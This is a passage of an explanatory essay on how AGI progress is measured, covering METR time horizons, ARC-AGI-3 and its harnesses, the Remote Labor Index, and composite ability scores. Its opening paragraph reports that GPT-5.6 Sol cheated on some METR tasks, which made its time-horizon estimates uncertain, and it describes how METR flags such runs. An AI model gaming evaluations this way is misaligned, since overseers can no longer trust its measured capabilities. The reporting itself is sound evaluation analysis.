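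Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. In June METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting these runs as successes raises the estimate, counting them as failures lowers it, and excluding them removes evidence from a set that already has few long tasks. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and several people then review the flagged runs.

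When Metavert checked METR's page on 6 October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra launched, it found no logged update after 8 May. Therefore, no published METR measurement supported claims about Astra's time horizon at that point. GPT-6 Astra is also no longer OpenAI's newest model, since IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the end of November, includes GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What METR's tasks leave out

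METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. Most jobs are not like that. An experienced employee knows the company's software, remembers why a colleague made an odd decision two years ago and can ask the customer what an ambiguous request meant. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so METR thinks its human times probably overestimate how long experts would take in their own jobs.

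Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Software can pass every test and still be badly organized and hard to maintain.

The tasks also cover a narrow range of subjects. METR examined data from other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon were 12 hours in one field and a thousandth of that in another, it could handle tasks longer than a working day in the first but only tasks of about 43 seconds in the second. A single time horizon therefore measures ability in one area, and its growth doesn't by itself show that a system has become more general.

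METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single long task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like fixing a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The time horizon therefore depends on memory within a task as well as planning, but METR does not test whether doing 99 tasks makes an agent better at the hundredth.

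### Games without instructions

METR's tests give agents a clear goal, and the agents usually have relevant knowledge from training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test that largely removes both advantages. The foundation's benchmarks build on François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press any of five keys, undo a move or select a cell, though many games allow only some of these actions. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The standard prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. The model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win.

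The designers avoid letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They allow only basic assumptions about objects, space, physics and things that act with a purpose. Later levels combine what the player has learned. In the maze-like game tu93, for example, the player must find a route and deal with guards and moving patrols. The designers also had programs press keys at random, and kept a level only if random play solved it no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

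There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the public games.

The scoring rewards players for using few actions. For each level that an agent completes, the basic score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first try. If people needed 10 actions and the agent needed 20, it gets 25%. If it needed 100, it gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The formula gives slightly more than full marks for beating the human figure, within limits that stop a few brilliant levels from making up for unfinished ones. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1/15 and level 5 has a weight of 5/15.

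This score depends on both how much of a game an agent completes and how efficiently it does so. For example, an agent scores 44% if it completes all five levels but needs 50% more actions than people on each. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The scores are close even though only the first agent has understood the whole game.

### How well people do

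ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. Many games had six or more successful players, but an average person could still fail quite a few. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

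A player who completes every game as efficiently as the typical successful person would score close to 100%. This standard is demanding, but ordinary people can reach it. Participants came from varied occupations, had no special training and spent a median of 7.4 minutes on each attempt.

AI systems were far below both levels when the benchmark launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Since then, GPT-5.6 Sol has reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 has reached 30.2%, and Astra raised the official score to 62.7% in September.

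### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same semi-private games. The Standard harness gives models from every company the same simple interface. The model can carry notes from one move to the next but must decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction in long games.

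Suppose a model playing a game steps on a blue tile and sees a wall disappear. It hypothesizes that the tile works only once and plans to test this by stepping on it again. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning available on the next move, while the Standard harness leaves the model with only what it wrote in its notes. If it wrote only "blue tile opens wall", it may waste moves later by relying on a tile that no longer works.

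ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table rounds costs to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
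| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the bottom row, where Astra with the Provider Adapter and effort set to none still beat its best result with the Standard harness by 34 percentage points. Keeping its earlier work evidently helped Astra much more than thinking longer before each move. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run rather than average several, so small differences, such as that between 98.6% and 99.9%, probably don't mean much.

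The Provider Adapter also made Astra cheaper to run, because the model didn't have to work out the same things again. On cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. The 99.9% run still cost about $342 per game, compared with $12.78 per attempt for a human participant before bonuses.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once leading models understand a game's rules, they usually play about as efficiently as people, although it had expected AI systems to need more exploration even in games they could solve. This suggests that Astra lost most of its points with the Standard harness by failing to finish levels rather than by finishing them slowly.

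OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

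| Model and games | Official harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two rows aren't fully comparable. The public games are easier than the private ones according to the original paper, but harder than the semi-private set according to ARC Prize's later testing policy. Still, the gaps are too large for the harness alone or the model alone to explain them. Sol with the better harness scored well below Astra with the worse one.

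News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a mistake that TNW admits making. Those scores come from different harnesses as well as different models. When both models use the official harness, the score still rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

### Whether a score belongs to the model or the system

ARC Prize originally kept specialized harnesses off its official leaderboard because they can contain much of the solution. Researchers had built harnesses using three public games, and the foundation then tried them on other games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% both ways. The Duke harness probably supplied a strategy devised by its designers that suited the first game but not the second, so it raised the score without making the system much more general.

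In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, researchers at Google DeepMind argue for testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may not be able to separate the model from the rest of the system. Even if they could, a test of the model alone would be a poor guide to what users get. The researchers also note that the human brain has specialized parts, and nobody tests a person's reasoning with their memory removed.

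They acknowledge that this approach has an awkward consequence. If a model's intelligence depends on its harness, a person also becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can look up the date of a battle online, the question tests its ability to search rather than its memory of history. The researchers therefore want people in comparison groups to have the same tools as the AI system.

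This last condition doesn't settle which of Astra's scores is the fairer comparison with people. Human testers had no scratch pad, whereas Astra could write notes with either harness, but the testers could also keep their train of thought from one key press to the next. The Standard harness leaves a model somewhat like Henry Molaison with a notebook. Molaison was a patient who could not form lasting memories of new events. Retaining the model's reasoning arguably makes its situation more like an ordinary person's.

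Unlike the Duke harness, the adapter relies on two settings that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and neither setting contains a strategy for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness removes something the model has learned to rely on. On these grounds, 99.9% is a legitimate score for the system OpenAI's customers can use.

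ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness. In its reply to OpenAI's July results, reported by The Decoder, it said that official scores use the same approach for everyone, with no provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. A flexible system should cope with an unfamiliar memory limit by writing better notes. Astra partly did this by inventing a compact notation for objects, rules and planned moves, but it still got stuck far more often than with the adapter. The lower score therefore reflects a real weakness. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels the harness.

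Scores from other harnesses are harder to interpret. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. How much this result means depends heavily on which games the developers used and whether they had studied them. On the public games, even a program that replays recorded human moves scores 100%. A good check would be to freeze the harness and test it on unfamiliar tasks of a different kind. If it still improves the model's scores, it is working more like a better memory than a set of stored answers.

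METR's time horizons also measure systems, each made up of a model and its harness. METR tries several harnesses on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable one for each model and fixes faults before the main test. This gives a better idea of what each model can achieve, but differences between models' results may be partly due to their harnesses. ARC's Standard harness avoids that problem but may understate what the models can do in practice.

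### What the games leave out

When ARC Prize announced Astra's results, it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at launch that solving the benchmark would not be proof of AGI. The games are small, their rules never change by chance, and each has a fixed goal that the player has to discover. In a job, there may be no single right goal, and an action that works one day may annoy a customer the next.

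The ARC-AGI-3 games require no language, specialist knowledge or cooperation. This makes them a cleaner test of learning but leaves out much of what people use their intelligence for. Most can be finished within minutes, so they show little about whether an agent can pursue a goal for days. A system could score highly on ARC-AGI-3 and still have a short time horizon on office work.

The score also doesn't fully account for how a system became good at learning such games. It counts moves within a game, but not the computation behind each move or the experience a model gained in training. ARC Prize thinks that companies trained models on many puzzles resembling its earlier benchmarks, perhaps unintentionally. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The numbering wasn't secret, but the model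 would have had to see it somewhere. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the private games differ from the public ones to make this kind of preparation harder. A company could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to rule it out.

### Complete paid projects

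A more direct way to test whether agents can do paid work is to give them jobs that someone has already paid for. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work the client got. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average.

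An agent gets the same brief and files that a freelancer was given and has to produce the complete result. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the test appeared, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Typical faults included damaged or missing files, unfinished work and poor quality.

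A rough comparison with METR's results shows how much the kind of task matters. Extending METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a month later, to a 29-hour task gives a success rate of 26%, about ten times the best rate on the Remote Labor Index. The two rates come from different systems, and 29 hours is outside the range that METR trusts, but task length alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to judge how something looks or sounds, which is difficult to train with automatic scores. Human evaluators can also reject work for faults that a program would never check for.

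The 2.5% figure is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026 because models have improved so much since it was measured. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the best official score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. A low score on paid projects could also rise quickly, especially because a project fails if one essential part is missing. If an agent fixed the last fault in many projects at once, it would seem to improve suddenly.

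More recent evidence on Astra's ability to do paid work is mixed. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working with text commands. These are strong results, but Astra still fails often at the skill that Greg Brockman linked to the start of the AGI era. TNW reports that in Artificial Analysis's independent tests, Astra improved at long knowledge work but got worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance.

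EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test OpenAI created to compare AI systems' work with that of professionals from 44 occupations. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the missing result leaves a gap in the case for calling Astra AGI under that definition.

Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out physical jobs and projects that require talking with the client, so it doesn't test whether an agent can ask a useful question, negotiate a deadline or notice that the client wants the wrong thing. Each project also ends when the agent hands over the files, whereas an employee usually has to deal with the consequences of their work and do the next job better.

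## Combining many abilities into one score

METR's tasks, the ARC-AGI-3 games and the Remote Labor Index each draw on only some of the abilities that people use at work and in daily life. Another approach is to test many abilities separately and add up the results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a "well-educated adult", and turns this definition into a score from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. Gary Marcus, whom Forrester faulted for moving away from a definition he had helped to write, is a co-author.

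### Ten abilities from human psychology

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which builds on the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many different tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. Factor analysis explains these patterns by a smaller number of underlying abilities. In the simplest case, person $i$'s standardized score on test $j$ is

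$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the person's underlying ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score. If a vocabulary test has a $\lambda$ of 0.8 and a general knowledge test 0.7, their scores should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a test of rotating shapes in one's head correlates much less with both, it probably depends on another ability.

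CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which things go together. The middle layer has broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top layer is general intelligence, or *g*, which explains why people who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this scheme, at least implicitly.

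Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the middle layer into ten abilities worth 10 percentage points each.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition, correct English | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
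| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems without a learned routine | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
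| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's scores are uneven, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Of the 43 points it lost, 10 were for memory storage and seven were for speed, on tests such as reaction time and moving a pointer.

A score of 100% is also a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as mastery of everything tested, not the level of someone with a college degree. For example, a system must do at least as well as someone at the 90th percentile to get full marks on the pattern puzzles. Most well-educated adults would therefore probably score below 100%, and GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean it has 57% of a typical adult's intelligence.

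Official scores don't seem to exist for models newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The definition isn't tied to a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system using the published task descriptions. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for companies to train on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals.

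### What the tests contain

The reading and writing tests require a system to count the r's in "raspberry", find the warranty period in a product manual, correct typing errors in a document of several pages, and write essays that would earn at least 4 out of 6 on a graduate admissions test. Some questions also test whether a system notices that a text doesn't contain the answer. GPT-5 got everything right, while GPT-4 lost points partly because it processed text as tokens instead of letters and could read only short documents.

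On-the-spot reasoning has five parts:

- **Deduction (2 points):** logic problems, with a pass mark of 86%, which is the human level.
- **Induction (4 points):** Raven's matrices, in which the solver completes a grid of patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two sets private and present the puzzles both as pictures and in words.
- **Theory of mind (2 points):** questions about what other people know. If a sealed can of crisps is mouldy inside, for instance, a shopper who picks it up probably doesn't know.
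- **Planning (1 point):** at least 90% on two benchmarks, including PlanBench's Blocksworld.
- **Adaptation (1 point):** the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player infers a sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and has to find a new rule when the old one changes without warning.

GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation. Newer models might well earn the adaptation point, since Hendrycks and colleagues relate that test to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did far better than any earlier model. But that point would add only 1% to the total.

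Memory accounts for 30 points. The working memory tests include putting nonsense words in alphabetical order, comparing two sequences of tones and answering questions about a film up to three hours long. For retrieval, a system might have to list uses for a pencil within a minute, or notice that a question about Napoleon's South African campaign has a false premise. GPT-5 scored 4 out of 6 for fluency and 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts.

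The storage tests take place in a new session, with external tools such as web search switched off, and many of them come after 48 hours of other experiences. In one, the system reads a 3,000-word story and later has to explain the characters' motives. In another, a user mentions that their weight has gone from 155 to 160 pounds and a week later asks for their body mass index, which the system should calculate from the new weight without a reminder. Other tests ask it to match names to faces, repeat a phone number or apply a procedure it learned the week before.

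Of the three abilities that people often take as signs of AGI, memory is worth 30 points, written language 10 and planning only one. None of the tests requires a system to work towards a goal for hours, so a model could get much better at the long tasks METR measures with little change in its score.

### Whether added memory should count

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers often rely on "capability contortions", workarounds that use a model's strengths to cover its weaknesses. Developers can put weeks of documents in a long context window, using working memory in place of long-term storage. They can also let the model search for facts to make up for its unreliable recall. Retrieval from a database also hides the lack of a memory that grows with the system's own experience. Hendrycks and colleagues think that such workarounds can make a system look more general than it is, and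 that long contexts require too much computation and become too unwieldy for work that depends on weeks of experience.

People use workarounds too, and nobody considers a surgeon less intelligent for keeping notes on patients. A workaround hides a missing ability only if it fails on some tasks where the real ability would succeed. Continual Learning Bench provides some evidence that such tasks exist, since even the best system, which kept its full history in the context window, missed most of the possible improvement.

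The zero for storage is puzzling, because ChatGPT could already remember facts from earlier chats when Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5. Either they didn't count this memory or they found it too weak to earn a point. They suggest that a proper long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) find in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* that memory in current systems is still largely external to the model. If only changes to the weights count, current assistants would probably still get zero.

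If a grader accepts an assistant's saved notes and chat history, the assistant could earn about six of the ten storage points, because those tests can be done in text. They cover preferences, procedures, stories, past conversations, short passages and lists. A good search of old chats should retrieve a phone number exactly. The other four points depend on remembering faces, voices, films and diagrams, which text notes capture poorly. A company's privacy rules could also lower the score. By default, Claude doesn't save information about a user's health, so it might fail the test about body mass index even though it could have stored the number.

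If GPT-5 scored six points for storage and nothing else changed, its total would rise from 57% to 63%. Even the full 10 points for storage wouldn't show that a system learns from its mistakes, because most of the storage tests measure only whether it remembers what someone told it.

### How the averaging rule changes the result

Adding up ten equally weighted scores gives their arithmetic mean, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores, is 0%.

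Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats both as special cases of the power mean

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$ and $n$ is the number of abilities. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean. At $p = -1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses even more. Fourati doesn't choose a single value of $p$ but averages $M_p$ over all values from −1 to 1:

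$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\, dp$$

The table applies these rules to two invented systems, to GPT-5's published scores and to the same scores with a different figure for storage.

| Profile | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 90%, one at 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| All ten abilities at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
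| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-5 with storage at 1% | 57% | 39% | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-5 with storage at 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% | 54% |

Fourati gives 24% for GPT-5, rather than 22%, and 7% for GPT-4. The difference for GPT-5 comes mainly from replacing zeros with a tiny positive number so that the calculation still works when $p$ is negative. This raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 16%. Fourati describes the number as the smallest competence that a test could detect, but a test with a few dozen questions can't distinguish one part in a million from zero. The coherence score is very sensitive to this choice. If the smallest detectable competence were 1%, GPT-5's score would be 36%.

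Using the geometric mean also makes the decision about whether to count saved notes as memory much more important. If the notes earned GPT-5 six storage points, its arithmetic mean would rise by 6 percentage points, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 58%.

Which average is better depends on how many of the abilities each job needs. Suppose each score is the probability of handling the part of a job that needs that ability. If every job needs just one ability and all ten are needed equally often, the arithmetic mean is the share of jobs that the system completes. The uneven system in the table completes 81% of them and the even one 60%. If every job needs all ten abilities and failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the scores. The uneven system never succeeds, and the even one succeeds 0.6% of the time. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order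 as this product. Real jobs lie between these cases. An accountant, for example, needs memory and arithmetic but rarely musical judgment.

Fourati supports the stricter rule by arguing that human abilities depend on one another, and that extreme imbalance in people tends to go with impairment rather than high intelligence. This argument works well for memory or reasoning, which people need for almost everything, but badly for hearing. Someone born deaf who uses sign language could score 0% for auditory processing and so have a geometric mean of 0%, even with full marks on everything else. The rule would give that person no general intelligence, so it can't be right for all ten abilities. A better rule might require a minimum level of the abilities most tasks need, and let the rest compensate for one another.

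As further evidence, Fourati compares the scores with other benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the ARC puzzles, GPT-5 scored 10% or 18% depending on the variant, and both results are closer to its 24% than to its arithmetic mean. GPT-4's 7% is close to the roughly 6% it scored on a set of difficult reasoning problems. This is weak support because the designers of those benchmarks chose how hard to make them, and easier puzzles would have produced different percentages for the same models.

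Fourati calls even 24% an upper bound, because each of the ten scores is itself an average. Applying a geometric mean to the parts of on-the-spot reasoning lowers that score from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if all five parts count equally, largely because GPT-5 failed the card-sorting test. Its auditory score falls from 60% to nearly zero. These drops seem to reflect a problem with the method more than a hidden weakness in GPT-5, because the more finely one divides the abilities, the more likely any system or person is to fail completely at one of them.

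### DeepMind's profile of percentiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, proposes ten faculties but gives no total score. The first eight are basic, and the last two combine several of the others. The framework treats reading as a kind of perception and writing as a kind of generation, rather than making language a separate faculty.

| Faculty | What it means | Closest part of Hendrycks and colleagues' score |
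|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Visual and auditory processing, reading |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Writing, speech and image generation |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Part of working memory |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience | Long-term memory storage, in part |
| Memory | Keeping and recalling information | General knowledge and the three memory abilities |
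| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | On-the-spot reasoning |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | None |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses, switching approach | Planning and adaptation |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | Mathematics |
| Social cognition | Understanding and responding to other people | Theory of mind |

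The DeepMind researchers expect a system that is seriously weak in any one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to measure it too.

An evaluation would have three stages. First, a system takes a wide range of tests aimed at particular faculties. The tests should be held out, so that developers can't see the questions or train on them, and an independent organization should check both the tests and the results. Next, a large sample of adults takes the same tests under the same conditions. The sample should be representative of the population, except that everyone should have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. Finally, the researchers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty.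 The resulting profile might place a system at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 10th for learning.

Percentiles are easier to interpret than points because they compare systems with actual people, but they can still mislead. The researchers suggest that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true proportion would be higher, but still well below half. A system could therefore fall below the median on a faculty or two and still have as broad a range of abilities as an ordinary adult.

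The profile still involves averaging, because testers have to combine many results into a score for each faculty. DeepMind's memory faculty covers both knowledge of the world and memory for specific events. A model that has far more knowledge than any person but no memory of the previous day's events might get a respectable overall score for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues make that gap easier to see by scoring memory storage separately.

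The two groups also differ on how a system may remember. The DeepMind researchers judge what a system can do regardless of how it does it, so saved notes in ChatGPT or Claude would count as memory, provided people in the human sample could use similar tools.

So far the framework is mainly a plan. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* illustrates its profiles with hypothetical systems and reports that good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests that exist are public, so their answers may be in models' training data. When Google announced the paper, it also launched a hackathon to create new tests on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. The shortage of learning tests matters most for the dispute over memory, because without such tests a profile couldn't distinguish a system that improves with experience from one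 that only stores it.

### How much the total can tell us

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their equal weights are one choice among many. If the three memory abilities counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each instead, it would score 74%. But no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 does at least as well on all ten abilities.

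Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth and because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on other tests well, which might justify giving them extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues don't do this because the relationship might not hold for AI systems. That is reasonable, but equal weights still favor areas that are divided into more abilities. Memory gets 30 points because it appears as three abilities. If it were a single ability, there would be eight in total and GPT-5 would score about 65%.

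The authors also anticipate the objection that a total can hide a disabling gap. They say a system that scored 90% overall but 0% for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Oddly, they still give the most prominence to a total that gives weak abilities no extra weight.

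A high enough total does rule out the worst gaps. A system that scored 95%, for example, could not have a zero for storage, because it would be missing only five points. But it could still fail the tests of both planning and adaptation, which together are worth only two points. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that most of the remaining progress needs only ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he said newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

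GPT-5's score doesn't support the claim in the essay's subtitle that it is "already halfway to AGI", because the remaining points may be harder to gain than the earlier ones. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total rose by 30 percentage points without any gain in storage, retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of the 43 points still missing.

The objection that human categories may not fit machines is harder to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. That makes human abilities a sensible checklist if AGI means matching people. But CHC theory groups tests because people's scores on them rise and fall together, and a machine's scores may not. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none on the tests of individual speech sounds, which include judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A person who can write down a whole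 talk can usually judge such rhymes too. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do on a new listening task.

DeepMind's researchers concede that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines and that machines already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving through laser scanners. They call their taxonomy a starting point and say researchers still need to show how weakness in each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

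## Whether the signs are good measures of generality

GPT-5's uneven results in listening tests raise a question about all three signs: do abilities that go together in people also go together in machines? Arguments from language, memory and agency to general intelligence usually need four premises, though few people state them all:

1. In people, these abilities go with general intelligence.
2. They go together in machines too.
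3. The tests that AI systems take really measure these abilities.
4. Together, the abilities are enough for general intelligence.

If all four are true, a system that does well on the tests is generally intelligent. The first two matter because nobody can test every ability. If abilities occur together, a system that has the tested ones probably has many untested ones too.

### The general factor in people

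In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed *g*, the general factor at the top of CHC theory, to explain the positive correlations he had found among mental test scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between two such tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

If $k$ tests all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, the largest single factor (strictly, the first principal component) accounts for this share of the variation in scores:

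$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.45 between them, the first factor explains about 50% of the variance in scores. With no correlation it would explain 10%, and there would be no meaningful general factor. In people, the general factor usually explains 40% to 50%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews further evidence that test batteries built separately by different researchers yield general factors that correlate above 0.95, and that *g* predicts education and job performance. This evidence supports the first premise well for language and memory, but less directly for agency, because intelligence tests don't involve tasks like running a project for a week. Correlations also allow exceptions, such as patients with aphasia or amnesia who lose one ability and keep most of the others.

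Psychologists still disagree about what causes *g*. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without a single underlying cause. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated processes and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250, which gives a correlation of 0.5, roughly what psychologists find. A later theory holds that abilities help one another grow, as when reading builds the vocabulary a child needs for other subjects.

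If *g* is a single capacity, a machine that had it should do well at everything. If *g* comes from shared processes or from the way children develop, a machine built differently may not show the same pattern.

### The general factor in language models

Several studies have looked for a general factor by treating language models as the test-takers. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied models from the GPT-3 period. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis at Oxford, used a public leaderboard of open models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

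| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of variation due to largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
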